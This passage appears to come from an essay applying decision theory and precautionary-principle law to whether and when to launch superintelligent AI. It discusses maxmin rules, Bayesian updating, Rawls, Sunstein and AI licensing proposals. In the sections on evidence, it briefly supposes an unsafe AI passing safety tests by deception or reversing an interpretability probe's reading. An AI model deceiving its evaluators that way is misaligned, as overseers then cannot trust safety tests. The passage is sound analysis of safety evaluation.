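- Uncertainty aversion. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue from an urn with unknown proportions. You could toss a fair coin to decide which bet to make, and this would give you an even chance of winning whatever the urn contained. The condition says that you must like the coin toss at least as much as either bet.
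- Certainty independence. If you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same guaranteed outcome.

The theorem derives the set of probabilities from a person's choices, so the set needn't include every probability the evidence allows, a distinction Epstein and Schneider (2003) make explicit in *Recursive multiple-priors*. Two governments could agree about the evidence and both satisfy the axioms, while one set the upper end of its range at 1.5% and the other at 5%. A government that wants to justify its choice to other people still has to use the evidence to defend its upper end.

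The rule also favors waiting whenever the probabilities in the set disagree about whether launching is better. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts two standards for preferring one option to another. The first requires a higher expected value under every probability in the set, and the second requires a higher minimum expected value. When waiting is worth exactly 0, launching meets both standards or neither, so the rule favors launching only if its expected value is positive under every probability in the set.

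As with maximin, waiting can lose this advantage once we count other dangers. Suppose the world also faces another catastrophe, with a loss of 99, that a safe superintelligence would prevent. If we wait, the probability of that catastrophe is between 0.5% and 6%, so the lowest expected value of waiting is now −5.94. For a system with a 0.1% to 5% probability of causing a catastrophe itself, the lowest expected value of launching is −4. Launching is then the better choice under maxmin expected utility.

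### How evidence moves the range

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. We multiply the odds of catastrophe by the likelihood of the evidence if the system is catastrophic, divided by its likelihood if the system is safe. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. If a test result is ten times as likely from a safe system as from a catastrophic one, the odds fall to 1 to 10 and the probability to 1 in 11, or about 9%. Lowering the probability from 50% to 1% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the system is safe.

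We update a range by applying the rule to every probability in it. The new upper end then determines whether someone using maxmin expected utility can launch.

| Upper end before | After evidence ten times likelier if safe | Ratio needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 9.1% | 99 |
| 70% | 18.9% | 231 |
| 99% | 90.8% | 9,801 |
| 100% | 100% | None is enough |

A single good test could end the waiting for someone who starts with the range 0.1% to 5%. Under minimax regret, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 would be enough, because only the midpoint of the updated range has to fall below 1%. Researchers could try to meet this threshold.

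A likelihood ratio of 99 could still be hard to reach. If every safe system passes a test, that ratio means the test also passes only about 1% of unsafe systems, and nobody can measure that rate on superintelligent systems before building some. Two tests with a ratio of ten each would combine to give a ratio of 100, but only if their errors are independent. A system that can pass one test by deception may well pass the other the same way, and then the second pass adds little evidence.

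The ratio may also have a range. If a test misses somewhere between 10% and 50% of unsafe systems, a pass could be ten times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, or only twice as likely. We have to use the weaker figure to update the upper end of our probability range, so 50% falls only to 33%. If we can't rule out that a deceptive system would pass every time, the upper end doesn't fall at all.

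In the last row of the table, which matters most for the question of endless waiting, the upper end stays at 100% however much favorable evidence arrives. Excluding 100% itself doesn't help, because the range still includes probabilities close enough to 100% to remain near it after any given test. The lower end likewise stays at 0%, so the midpoint stays at 50%. Under this method, people who say that the probability "could be anything" can't learn from the evidence, though they may think they are being open-minded.

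Maximum likelihood updating avoids this problem by keeping only the probabilities that made the evidence most likely, but it discards too many others. Suppose we start with a range of 0% to 100% for the probability of catastrophe, and the system passes a test that all safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass. A pass was most likely if the probability of catastrophe was 0%, so we would discard every other probability and launch after one test. Neither method gives a sensible result from a starting range that wide, and I see no alternative to arguing for a narrower one.

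### Evidence that makes the range wider

More evidence doesn't always narrow a range of probabilities. Suppose we know that the probability of catastrophe is exactly 0.9%, just under the break-even point. Researchers then build a probe of the system's internal workings that prints "safe" or "unsafe". The system may have learned to reverse the reading, so they know only that the probability of a correct reading is between 10% and 90%, whether or not the system is safe.

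If the probe prints "safe" and is right 90% of the time, the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.1%. If it is right only 10% of the time, a "safe" result is evidence of danger, and the probability rises to 7.6%. The probability was a single number before the test and is now a range from 0.1% to 7.6%. An "unsafe" result produces the same range, but with 7.6% for the reliable probe and 0.1% for the unreliable one. Statisticians call this dilation, because the range widens whatever the result.

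Before the reading, every rule in the table recommends launching. After it, maxmin expected utility and minimax regret both recommend waiting, and we could have predicted this without knowing what the probe would print. A Bayesian who put the probe's reliability at 50% would ignore the reading and launch. That seems better to me, because nobody has learned anything about whether the system is safe.

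Widening the range is more reasonable when the evidence shows that our forecasts were poor. Epstein and Schneider describe a model in which a large forecasting error widens the range used for the next forecast, and the range narrows again only gradually. If an AI system suddenly gained an ability nobody expected, that would be a good reason to widen our range in the same way.

### Plans that a later self won't carry out

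The probe can also lead a government that uses maxmin expected utility to abandon its best plan. Before the probe is read, the plan to launch regardless of the reading has an expected value of 0.1. But the government can foresee that it will wait after either reading and end up with 0. It would therefore prefer not to look at the probe, and would even accept a small loss to avoid looking. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, which occurs when someone makes the best plan by their own standards, learns something the plan allowed for, and no longer wants to follow it.

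Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think that results like this discredit the whole approach. Their main example is an urn with 40 black balls and 80 others that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays 10 on red or yellow wins with probability two thirds. The same bet on black or yellow could win with a probability as low as one third, so a cautious person plans to bet on red or yellow. Then they learn that the ball drawn isn't yellow. The probability of black, which was one third, could now be anything from one third to one, while the probability of red could be anything from zero to two thirds, so the cautious person switches to black.

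Al-Najjar and Weinstein go through the ways of coping with this and object to each:

- People who don't foresee the switch may pay a small fee to keep the red bet available and then abandon it. They finish with the black-or-yellow bet minus the fee, when they could have had it for nothing.
- People who do foresee the switch may refuse free information.
- People can stick to the plan by discarding whichever probabilities would upset it, as the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose. But then their beliefs depend on things other than the facts. Suppose a person can first pay 3 to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 10. Once yellow has been ruled out, those who paid bet on red and those who didn't bet on black, although they have the same information and the same choice. Only the money already spent differs.

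Epstein and Schneider's answer is a condition on the starting set of probabilities, which they call rectangularity. A set is rectangular if combining any member's probabilities for what the news will be with any members' updated probabilities, even a different member's for each possible piece of news, always gives a probability that is also in the set. They prove that people who use maxmin expected utility at every stage are dynamically consistent if and only if their set is rectangular and they update each member by Bayes' rule.

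In the probe example, the set fails the test. The 7.6% after "safe" comes from a probe that is usually wrong, while the 7.6% after "unsafe" comes from one that is usually right, and no single reliability produces both. To pass the test, we have to add the combination of the two, in which catastrophe has a probability of 7.6% whatever the probe prints. The starting range then becomes 0.1% to 7.6%, and we wait both before and after the reading. This makes us consistent, but only because we have discarded our knowledge that the probability was 0.9%.

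Epstein and Schneider concede much the same about the urn, where enlarging the set reverses the cautious choice the theory was meant to explain. They think rectangularity is natural where people form beliefs one step at a time, as in finance. Regulators could do the same by setting a range of probabilities for the next test result after each possible history of earlier results, since a set built this way is rectangular.

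Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this unsatisfying because whether the condition holds depends on what people will learn. In the urn example, it holds if they will learn the exact color, or only whether the ball is black, but it fails if they will learn only whether it is yellow. That last case is ordinary, and a theory of rational choice should be able to handle it. I think this objection is strong for AI, where regulators have limited control over which evidence turns up.

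Siniscalchi, replying in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but denies that they are embarrassing. A theory can keep any two of three things: complete freedom in people's attitudes to unknown odds, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider restrict the attitudes, Hanany and Klibanoff let past possibilities matter, and Siniscalchi gives up consistency. On this view, people refuse information because they can't commit to a plan in advance, not because they dislike information. If they could commit, information would never hurt them, because they could plan to ignore it.

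Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues instead that the examples depend on an unjustified assumption about what people expect to learn. An investor knows that a drug has a one-third chance of performing normally, but not how the remaining two thirds divide between good and bad performance. In the usual argument, she expects the company to reveal only whether performance is bad. If she thinks it might also publish everything or nothing, her plan has to cover several possible reports, and changing her mind after one of them needn't contradict the plan. Hill concludes that people turn down information only when it would displace other information they were expecting.

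This helps less with a scheduled safety test whose possible results everyone knows. If people expect exactly those results, then according to Hill's analysis their starting beliefs must satisfy essentially Epstein and Schneider's condition, which brings back the problem of the enlarged range.

Siniscalchi's reply is more useful for public decisions, because a legislature has some power to bind officials. It could specify before a test which results permit a launch. Many tests wouldn't need such a rule. If the range is 0.1% to 5% and everyone accepts that a pass is ten times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, the best plan in advance is to launch after a pass, and officials will still want to launch once they see one.

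### What waiting has to buy

A person may have good reason to wait without being pessimistic, even if they assign catastrophe a single probability and would launch if the choice were now or never. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. If development would permanently destroy a wilderness and we may later learn more about its value, preserving it today has option value because we can still develop it tomorrow. A calculation that replaces the uncertain future with its average omits this value.

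Let the probability of catastrophe be 0.5%, with *B* = 1 and *L* = 99 as before. Launching now is worth 0.5. Waiting for a test that every safe system passes and that catches 90% of unsafe ones is worth

0.995 × 1 − 0.0005 × 99 ≈ 0.95

before we subtract the cost of the delay. The test therefore adds about 0.45. All of that comes from what we learn. If researchers learned nothing in the meantime, we would face the same choice later and would have paid for the delay. The learning might come from research, from safety tests like those in Bostrom's model, or from scaling up a weaker version of the technology.

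The information must also be able to change the decision. If the starting probability is 50%, passing this test lowers it to 9%, still far above the break-even point. We would wait whatever the result, so the test has no value unless other tests will follow.

If the irreversible harms of delay exceed 0.45 in the example, there is no longer a case for waiting. Pointing out that the catastrophe is irreversible doesn't restore that case, because the size of *L* already accounts for the irreversibility.

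After one pass, the probability of catastrophe is about 0.05%, and a second, independent test of the same quality would add only about 0.045. If the delay from each test loses 0.1, we should launch after the first pass. For someone who uses maxmin expected utility with the range 0.1% to 5%, the upper end is still 0.5% after the first pass, so they should run a second test and then stop. Once waiting has a downside, neither rule leads to endless testing, provided that the tests are informative and the upper end starts below 100%.

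The prospect of learning doesn't always favor caution. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), studied consumption that gradually builds up a hazard, as burning fossil fuels does. Expecting better science gives people a reason to consume less until it arrives, but also a reason to consume more, because they will be better able to adjust later. For a standard family of utility functions, the first reason outweighs the second only if relative risk aversion is below one. The second reason is much weaker for superintelligence, since nobody could adjust after extinction.

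### When to stop waiting

Mathematicians treat such choices as optimal stopping problems, in which a person watches information arrive and decides when to take an action that ends the process. Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, trace the version with unknown probabilities to work by Frank Riedel in 2009. There, the person picks the stopping rule with the highest expected payoff under the least favorable probability in a set.

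The standard way to solve such problems is to work backwards from the final date, which requires a set that is stable under pasting. If we follow one member of the set up to some date and another after it, the combination must also be a member. This is Epstein and Schneider's condition in another form. A few scenarios can't make up such a set, because pasting them together at different dates keeps generating new ones. Mazzon and Tankov report that combining stability under pasting with Bayesian learning restricts the set very severely.

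They give up consistency over time to keep both the learning and a short list of scenarios. In one of their examples, the owner of a coal-fired power plant doesn't know which climate policy is coming, watches carbon emissions for clues, and has to decide when to close the plant. They also drop the worst-case rule, which they think may suit catastrophic climate risks but can lead investors to miss good opportunities that depend on more favorable scenarios.

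Their alternative, which Klibanoff and others developed, averages over the scenarios but gives extra weight to the bad ones. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is either 0.1% or 1.5%, and we find these equally credible. Launching is worth 0.9 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so a plain average favors it. If we count losses double, the loss becomes 1.0, which outweighs the gain of 0.9, so we wait. The answer therefore depends on how cautious we are, and we don't have to consider only the worst case. But we have to say how credible each scenario is, and people who disagree about the odds of catastrophe will probably disagree about that too.

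Mazzon and Tankov assume that the plant owner chooses a stopping rule at the start and keeps to it. An owner might manage this, but a government would need a law that still held years later, when the officials in charge might have good reasons, by their own standards, to break it.

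## The legal argument for regulating AI by its worst case

Some legal scholars want governments to regulate AI before anyone can estimate its dangers, and they defend this with plain maximin, which doesn't use a range of probabilities. They know that the rule is too cautious for most decisions, so they rely on John Rawls to justify making an exception for AI. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes the special circumstances in which a sensible person would follow maximin.

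### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought they should compare societies by the position of the worst-off, because any of them might end up there. He called maximin a rule of thumb and gave three conditions for using it, which Sunstein sets out:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
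- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the three conditions supported maximin most strongly in combination. When all three hold, a person who gambles can gain almost nothing and lose a great deal.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi objected in the 1970s that only people with an infinite aversion to risk would choose by maximin. Most people would accept a slightly lower floor for much larger gains. Harsanyi's alternative, as *Original position arguments* describes it, was to treat every outcome as equally likely and maximize expected utility. Suppose everyone in one society gets 40, while in another half the people get 100 and half get 39. Maximin picks the first society, and Harsanyi's rule picks the second because its average is higher,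 at 69.5. The second society looks better, but if 40 is a tolerable life then so is 39, and Rawls's third condition for using maximin fails. The example is a good objection to using maximin everywhere, but Rawls did not propose that.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied the conditions for using maximin to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). In his example, which Sunstein quotes, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the second. You might prefer the first if you knew that the chance of being shot was only one in ten million. If you have no idea of the odds, it makes little sense to risk your life for an extra $50.

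Gardiner's principle is to take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is also "realistic". He compared this to buying insurance and applied it to climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks the crops example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason for caution in applying the argument to any new technology.

### Maximin for AI

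In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue that AI suits a maximin strategy because nobody can predict how it will develop and hundreds of experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. They conclude that regulators should act against plausible worst cases now, since the uncertainty could take decades to resolve. They propose regulation rather than a ban. Firms would need approval before developing a new AI system or using one in a new context, and regulators would oversee its design, training and testing.

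They give four replies to the charge that this would sacrifice AI's benefits:

- Many of the benefits bring harms with them. Economic growth from AI, for example, could put people out of work and increase inequality. Regulation also need not stop all deployment.
- Avoiding extinction can justify giving up enormous gains, because human existence is already extremely valuable and people would go on innovating without superhuman AI.
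- Regulators could relax the rules in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid that AI might help to deflect.
- We have a moral duty to err on the side of caution, especially since future generations will still be able to speed up.

The second reply is the most important because it comes close to Rawls's second condition. It is persuasive when applied to humanity over many centuries, but less so when applied to a patient who needs a new treatment soon. The first reply is weaker, since unemployment doesn't make a cure for cancer any less valuable.

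In his shorter article, Tokson repeated the maximin argument and defended rough estimates of extinction risk. These positions can be compatible, because a rough estimate may still be too unreliable for an expected-value calculation. But the more he persuades us to trust the estimates, the less reason we have to use maximin.

A more serious difficulty is that maximin doesn't recommend licensing. Tokson writes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. But a licensed system could still cause extinction, so maximin would rank licensing no higher than no regulation, however much licensing lowered the probability of extinction. Phillips-Robins (2022) makes the same point about pandemics in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. No available policy rules out the worst pandemic, so maximin doesn't help officials choose between policies.

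### Sunstein's four objections

Arbel and colleagues cite an earlier article by Sunstein in support of maximin. In his 2024 essay, Sunstein examines the argument from Rawls and Gardiner and discusses four objections to it, starting with the one he considers weakest.

The triviality objection is that Rawls's second condition limits maximin to cases where we would lose little by following it and no one would dispute it. If we could remove a possible catastrophe for $1, we should obviously pay. Serious precautions usually cost far more, and Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He concludes that anyone who wants to use maximin in real disputes must defend it when it requires large sacrifices, which means giving up the second condition.

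Gardiner had answered an earlier version of this charge in *Ethics and climate change* (2010), using a hypothetical case in which we could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by slowing our accumulation of luxury goods by two years. The goods might be worth a vast sum, yet we could reasonably care little about the delay. The second condition therefore covers more than trivial cases, though we need a moral judgement about which losses matter.

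Economists objected to Rawls that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, and Sunstein rejects the objection. He illustrates it with a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks the second, which is absurd. But the odds in this example are known, and Rawls recommended maximin only when they aren't. The same answer works against Phillips-Robins's example of a heart drug with a 0.001% chance of a hidden safety problem. Sunstein concedes that the objection has some force if we know that the probability is between, say, 0.02% and 0.05%, because every figure in that range is small.

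He also rejects the claim that uncertainty does not exist, because he doubts that the probabilities revealed by people's choices are worth acting on. Phillips-Robins disagrees and uses a Dutch book argument, which shows that people whose bets break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, is certain to lose 20 cents. Phillips-Robins accepts that people can refuse strange bets, but correctly points out that officials cannot refuse to choose a policy. However, an official who chooses one policy by maximin has not bought both tickets, so the policy may turn out badly but isn't certain to.

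Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare. He largely agrees, and says the argument may then apply only to exotic cases. But he adds that such cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

### A rough test for when to use maximin

Sunstein suggests deciding case by case whether maximin is worth following, and illustrates this with two options whose odds nobody knows.

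| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | −5 |
| Second option | 15 | −6 |

Maximin picks the first option because its worst outcome is −5 and the second's is −6, even though the second's best outcome is better by 5. If the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, the second option may well be better, but maximin is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death.

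Adding a probability shows how much this matters. Suppose both options have their good outcome in one state of the world and their bad outcome in the other. With the figures given, the second option has the higher expected value unless the bad state is more than 83% likely. If the gap between the two bad outcomes is really 100 points, the first option is better if the bad state is more than 4.8% likely.

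Sunstein then imagines a technology with a best case of $2 billion a year in net benefits and a worst case of a $10 million loss. Under maximin, we would ban it. The ban would have the higher expected value only if the loss were more than 99.5% likely, so Sunstein's doubts about banning it seem right even if nobody knows the odds.

Sunstein favors maximin when one option's worst case is far worse than the alternative's and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. Officials can sometimes judge both conditions without any probabilities, provided they can say roughly how much better or worse each outcome is.

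The test makes the exact probability less important, but not irrelevant. If the break-even probability is 1%, people who put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, 20% or 60% can all agree to wait. Someone who puts it at 0.1% still has reason to object.

Sunstein's test also accounts for other uses of the money. He imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of less severe hazards, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, the society would spend heavily on every possible catastrophe, but paying to eliminate even one might leave nothing for the hazards almost certain to happen.

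### Are the forgone gains small?

Whether AI meets Rawls's second condition depends on the precaution. The most modest of the three compared here, incident reporting, is already part of European law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act requires companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to regulators.

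| Precaution | What we give up if the system is safe | Does it rule out an AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Everything superintelligence would have added | Yes, if every country enforces it |
| Ten-year delay | Ten years of those gains, including any lives that better medicine would have saved | Only during the delay, unless researchers learn how to launch safely |
| Incident reporting and similar duties | The cost of compliance | No |

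The condition is hardest to meet for the permanent ban. In Table A, the ban means losing 1,360 years of life, which nobody could call small, though someone who counts future generations, as in Table B, might accept that loss.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Jonathan Aldred takes the second condition, that we care little for gains, to be met when the bad outcome is so terrible that no gain could outweigh it. This reading would help defenders of a ban, because a ban would then meet the condition whatever gains it gave up. But it makes the second condition nearly redundant, because any outcome terrible enough to satisfy it would also satisfy the third. It also doesn't settle whether to ban superintelligence if superintelligence might prevent extinction from some other cause, since both banning it and allowing it would then risk a loss that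 no gain could outweigh.

A ten-year delay resembles Gardiner's postponed luxuries for people who are healthy and comfortable, but not for people who would die during the wait. Rawls could ignore this difference because everyone in his thought experiment faces the same choice. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that real climate policy has neither a single chooser nor well-defined options. Nobody knows in enough detail how to run the world's energy system without carbon emissions, so we can't assume that a cheap way to avoid catastrophe is available. The same objection applies to delaying superintelligence, because after ten years we might still not know how to launch it safely. They add that strict rules in one country may only push polluting industries into others, and AI companies could move too.

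Reporting duties easily meet Rawls's second condition, since they would hardly slow down medicine. But Rawls was writing about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and reporting duties don't guarantee one. So although the least burdensome precautions meet the condition best, maximin gives no reason to adopt them, because the worst outcome could still happen.

Expected value provides a better argument for the duties. As before, a safe launch gains 1 and a catastrophe loses 99. Suppose the duties subtract 0.01 from either outcome. They are worth having if they make enough dangerous systems safe to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. For someone who starts from 5%, that means preventing only one catastrophe in 500. For the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who started from 0.12%, it means preventing one in twelve. People at either starting point could support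 the same duties while still disagreeing about the odds.

### Realistic threats and probability

Gardiner needs the requirement that threats be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block any activity by describing a disaster it might cause. But calling a threat unrealistic sounds like calling it improbable, and the argument was for cases in which nobody knows the probabilities. Sunstein notices this problem and suggests that Gardiner must mean that we sometimes know one outcome's likelihood is trivial, even though we can't put numbers on the likelihoods of the others.

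Phillips-Robins thinks that any such threshold depends on probabilities. We might accept a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant but refuse a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory. If we have the probabilities we need to set these limits, we might as well use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a threat plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as precedents, analogies or a coherent explanation of how it could happen, even if it is almost impossible. This standard doesn't require probabilities, but it counts too many threats as plausible. A regulator who combined it with maximin could have to forbid a valuable technology because of a threat that everyone thought would almost certainly never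 happen.

So the requirement does bring probability back, but only as a minimum. An official who judges that a catastrophe is at least 0.1% likely has a reason to take it seriously, but can't yet tell whether to launch if the break-even probability is 9%. Phillips-Robins is therefore too quick to say that a threshold gives us everything we need for cost-benefit analysis. Tokson's partial precedents fit this more limited purpose well, because they give us good reason not to dismiss the possibility of extinction even though they are poor guides to its exact probability.

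### When a condition stops holding

The argument for maximin lapses if circumstances change so that any of Rawls's conditions no longer holds, but launching could still be the wrong choice. If researchers established that the probability of catastrophe was 30%, for example, maximin would no longer apply, but waiting would still have the higher expected value, because 30% is above the break-even probability of 9% from the first section.

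Rawls later said that the first condition plays a minor role and that the other two are crucial. This suggests a good case for caution could hold even if we learned the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) similarly argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown odds does.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, shows how to give bad outcomes extra weight when we know the probabilities. In one version, we start with the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. If a catastrophe scores −900 and a safe launch 100, launching is worth

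−900 + (1 − *p*)² × 1,000

Waiting is worth 10, so we launch if *p* is below about 4.6%, roughly half the break-even probability under expected value. Buchak argues that we should be cautious in this way when we choose for other people, including future generations, whose attitudes to risk we don't know. Unlike maximin, her rule takes into account what we give up by taking precautions, and it allows a launch once the probability is low enough.

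The second condition could fail if another danger made the gains from AI vital. Arbel and colleagues suggest relaxing regulation during such an emergency and restoring it afterwards. That might work for an AI tool that tracks asteroids, but regulators might be unable to switch off a superintelligent system once the emergency was over.

The third condition would fail if the worst result of a launch became tolerable, perhaps because people could always shut the system down and repair the damage. The argument would also fail if catastrophe became too improbable to count as realistic. An agency would have to set that threshold in advance, and neither Gardiner nor the three lawyers give a figure.

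Arbel and colleagues allow the wait to end but don't specify when. They leave that decision to future generations who judge that the balance of costs and benefits has changed enough. Their licensing scheme could provide a threshold much sooner, because the standard for granting a license would also be the standard for ending the wait. They suggest that firms might have to justify a system's safety, transparency and resilience in a disaster, but they don't say how strong the justification must be. If regulators required certainty, the scheme would become a permanent ban.

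## The precautionary principle and the charge of paralysis

Governments have written the precautionary principle into many treaties, though they have not made maximin a legal rule. The most influential wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

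Principle 15 removes one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't specify how likely the damage must be or how much states should give up to prevent it. The word "cost-effective" doesn't settle either question, because a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a target, and somebody still has to choose the target.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to invoke the principle once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures must be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, and they must examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. A total ban may be disproportionate, though sometimes it is the only possible response. The right response may also be to start a research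 project or to do nothing.

The measures are provisional. Officials should keep them as long as the science is incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is still too high to impose on society. The measures can end once researchers settle the science or the remaining risk becomes acceptable. If the settled science showed a high risk, ordinary safety law would take over. The rule resembles an exit threshold, but the Commission gives no figure for an acceptable risk and calls the judgement political. A government that would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that would accept only 0.01% could both follow the guidelines.

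### A duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's existential threat. They think precaution has spread from environmental law to health and technology and become a general principle of international law. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in defence of precaution at the 1991 climate negotiations, when the science was less settled.

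Druzin and colleagues apply precaution to the right to life, which requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as to refrain from killing them. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights expects states to license and supervise dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must also regulate AI, including when a private company builds it and the victims live abroad.

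Courts have not settled whether precaution is a general principle of law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as one. The right-to-life cases also mostly concern dangers that people understand, such as a reservoir that could flood nearby homes, whereas experts still dispute whether AI could cause extinction.

Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove that their systems are safe, since developers hold most of the information. They accept that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. They think states should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the potential harms, including any existential threat. Nobody fully understands the effects of a general-purpose technology before using it, so a state that applied this condition literally would wait forever. Their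 main conclusion demands less, because it leaves states free to choose the form of regulation.

The right to life can also count in favor of AI. The Human Rights Committee lists life-threatening diseases among the threats that states must address, and UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, encourages states to use AI to protect life. A state might therefore breach its duty to protect life by banning a system that could cure those diseases, even if it imposed the ban to fulfill that duty.

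### Threat, knowledge and remedy

Some versions of the principle only permit regulation, while others require it. A permissive version helps a government defend a safety rule that a trading partner has challenged. In a dispute over asbestos, for example, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that governments may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Under a mandatory version, a government that waits for proof of harm is at fault. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, goes further and bars people from proceeding with an activity until they fully understand its potential adverse effects.

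The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a threat, a state of knowledge about it, and a remedy.

| Version | Threat | State of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
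| European Commission | Danger to health or the environment | Reasonable grounds for concern, but no firm estimate | Consider proportionate, provisional measures |
| World Charter for Nature | Potential adverse effects | Less than full understanding | Don't proceed |
| Catastrophe version | Catastrophe | Nobody can rule it out | Forbid whatever might cause it |

A version of the principle is stricter if weaker evidence or a milder harm can trigger it, or if its remedy is more drastic. Paralysis arises when very weak evidence triggers a complete prohibition, as in the last row.

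### How a strict version forbids everything

The charge of paralysis is the subject of Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle*. Sunstein grants that precaution can work like insurance and can draw attention to neglected problems. But there are risks on every side, so anyone who tries to be cautious about all of them will forbid every step, "including no step at all". Applied to AI, the argument against the catastrophe version runs as follows:

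1. Launching a superintelligent system might cause human extinction, and nobody can rule this out. The rule therefore forbids launching.
2. A permanent worldwide ban might also lead to catastrophe. A pandemic might kill people whom a safe system would have saved, countries might go to war over enforcement, or a government powerful enough to enforce the ban might become a permanent tyranny. Nobody can rule these out, so the rule forbids the ban.
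3. Without a ban, some company or country might launch. The rule therefore forbids leaving AI unregulated.
4. A temporary ban carries some of the same dangers as a permanent one. They may be less likely, but the rule ignores likelihood, so it forbids a temporary ban too.

A defender could limit the rule to harms that people cause. A pandemic would then not count against a ban that merely failed to prevent it. But a war over enforcing the ban would be an effect of the ban, so this reply answers only part of the second step.

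Manson compared the catastrophe version of the precautionary principle to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard objection to Pascal is that some other god might punish us for believing. Likewise, the remedy for one catastrophe might cause another.

Strict precaution can also be impossible because it costs too much. In Sunstein's example, a society facing up to 1,000 possible catastrophes might be unable to afford to eliminate them all, even if no precaution created a new danger.

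Sunstein still thinks regulators should take catastrophic risks into account. According to Farber, Sunstein has proposed several principles for doing so. Under the mildest, regulators must at least consider very unlikely disasters. Under a stronger one, they add a margin of safety whose size depends on its cost, and under the most aggressive, they try to eliminate the worst case.

### Making the conditions harder to meet

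One reply to the paralysis argument, which Gardiner gave, is to consider only dangers that meet a minimum standard of plausibility. This rules out far-fetched dangers, but both banning superintelligence and allowing it carry dangers with credible mechanisms. Pandemics and wars also have many precedents, while extinction caused by AI has none. If we kept raising the standard of evidence, we might therefore rule out the argument for a ban before the argument against it.

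In a 2014 book on the principle, the philosopher Daniel Steel uses two tests to look for a version that fits the problem. Under the consistency test, a version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, we choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

Suppose a version of the precautionary principle defines the threat as an event that kills tens of millions of people and requires only a credible mechanism as evidence. It recommends a permanent ban on superintelligence because a superintelligent system could kill that many people. It also recommends against the ban because a war over enforcement could kill as many, so the ban fails the consistency test. If we narrow the threat to human extinction, the ban may pass, provided nobody has a credible account of how the ban would cause extinction. A ten-year delay might pass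 too, and if it protected us equally well, the efficiency test would favor it.

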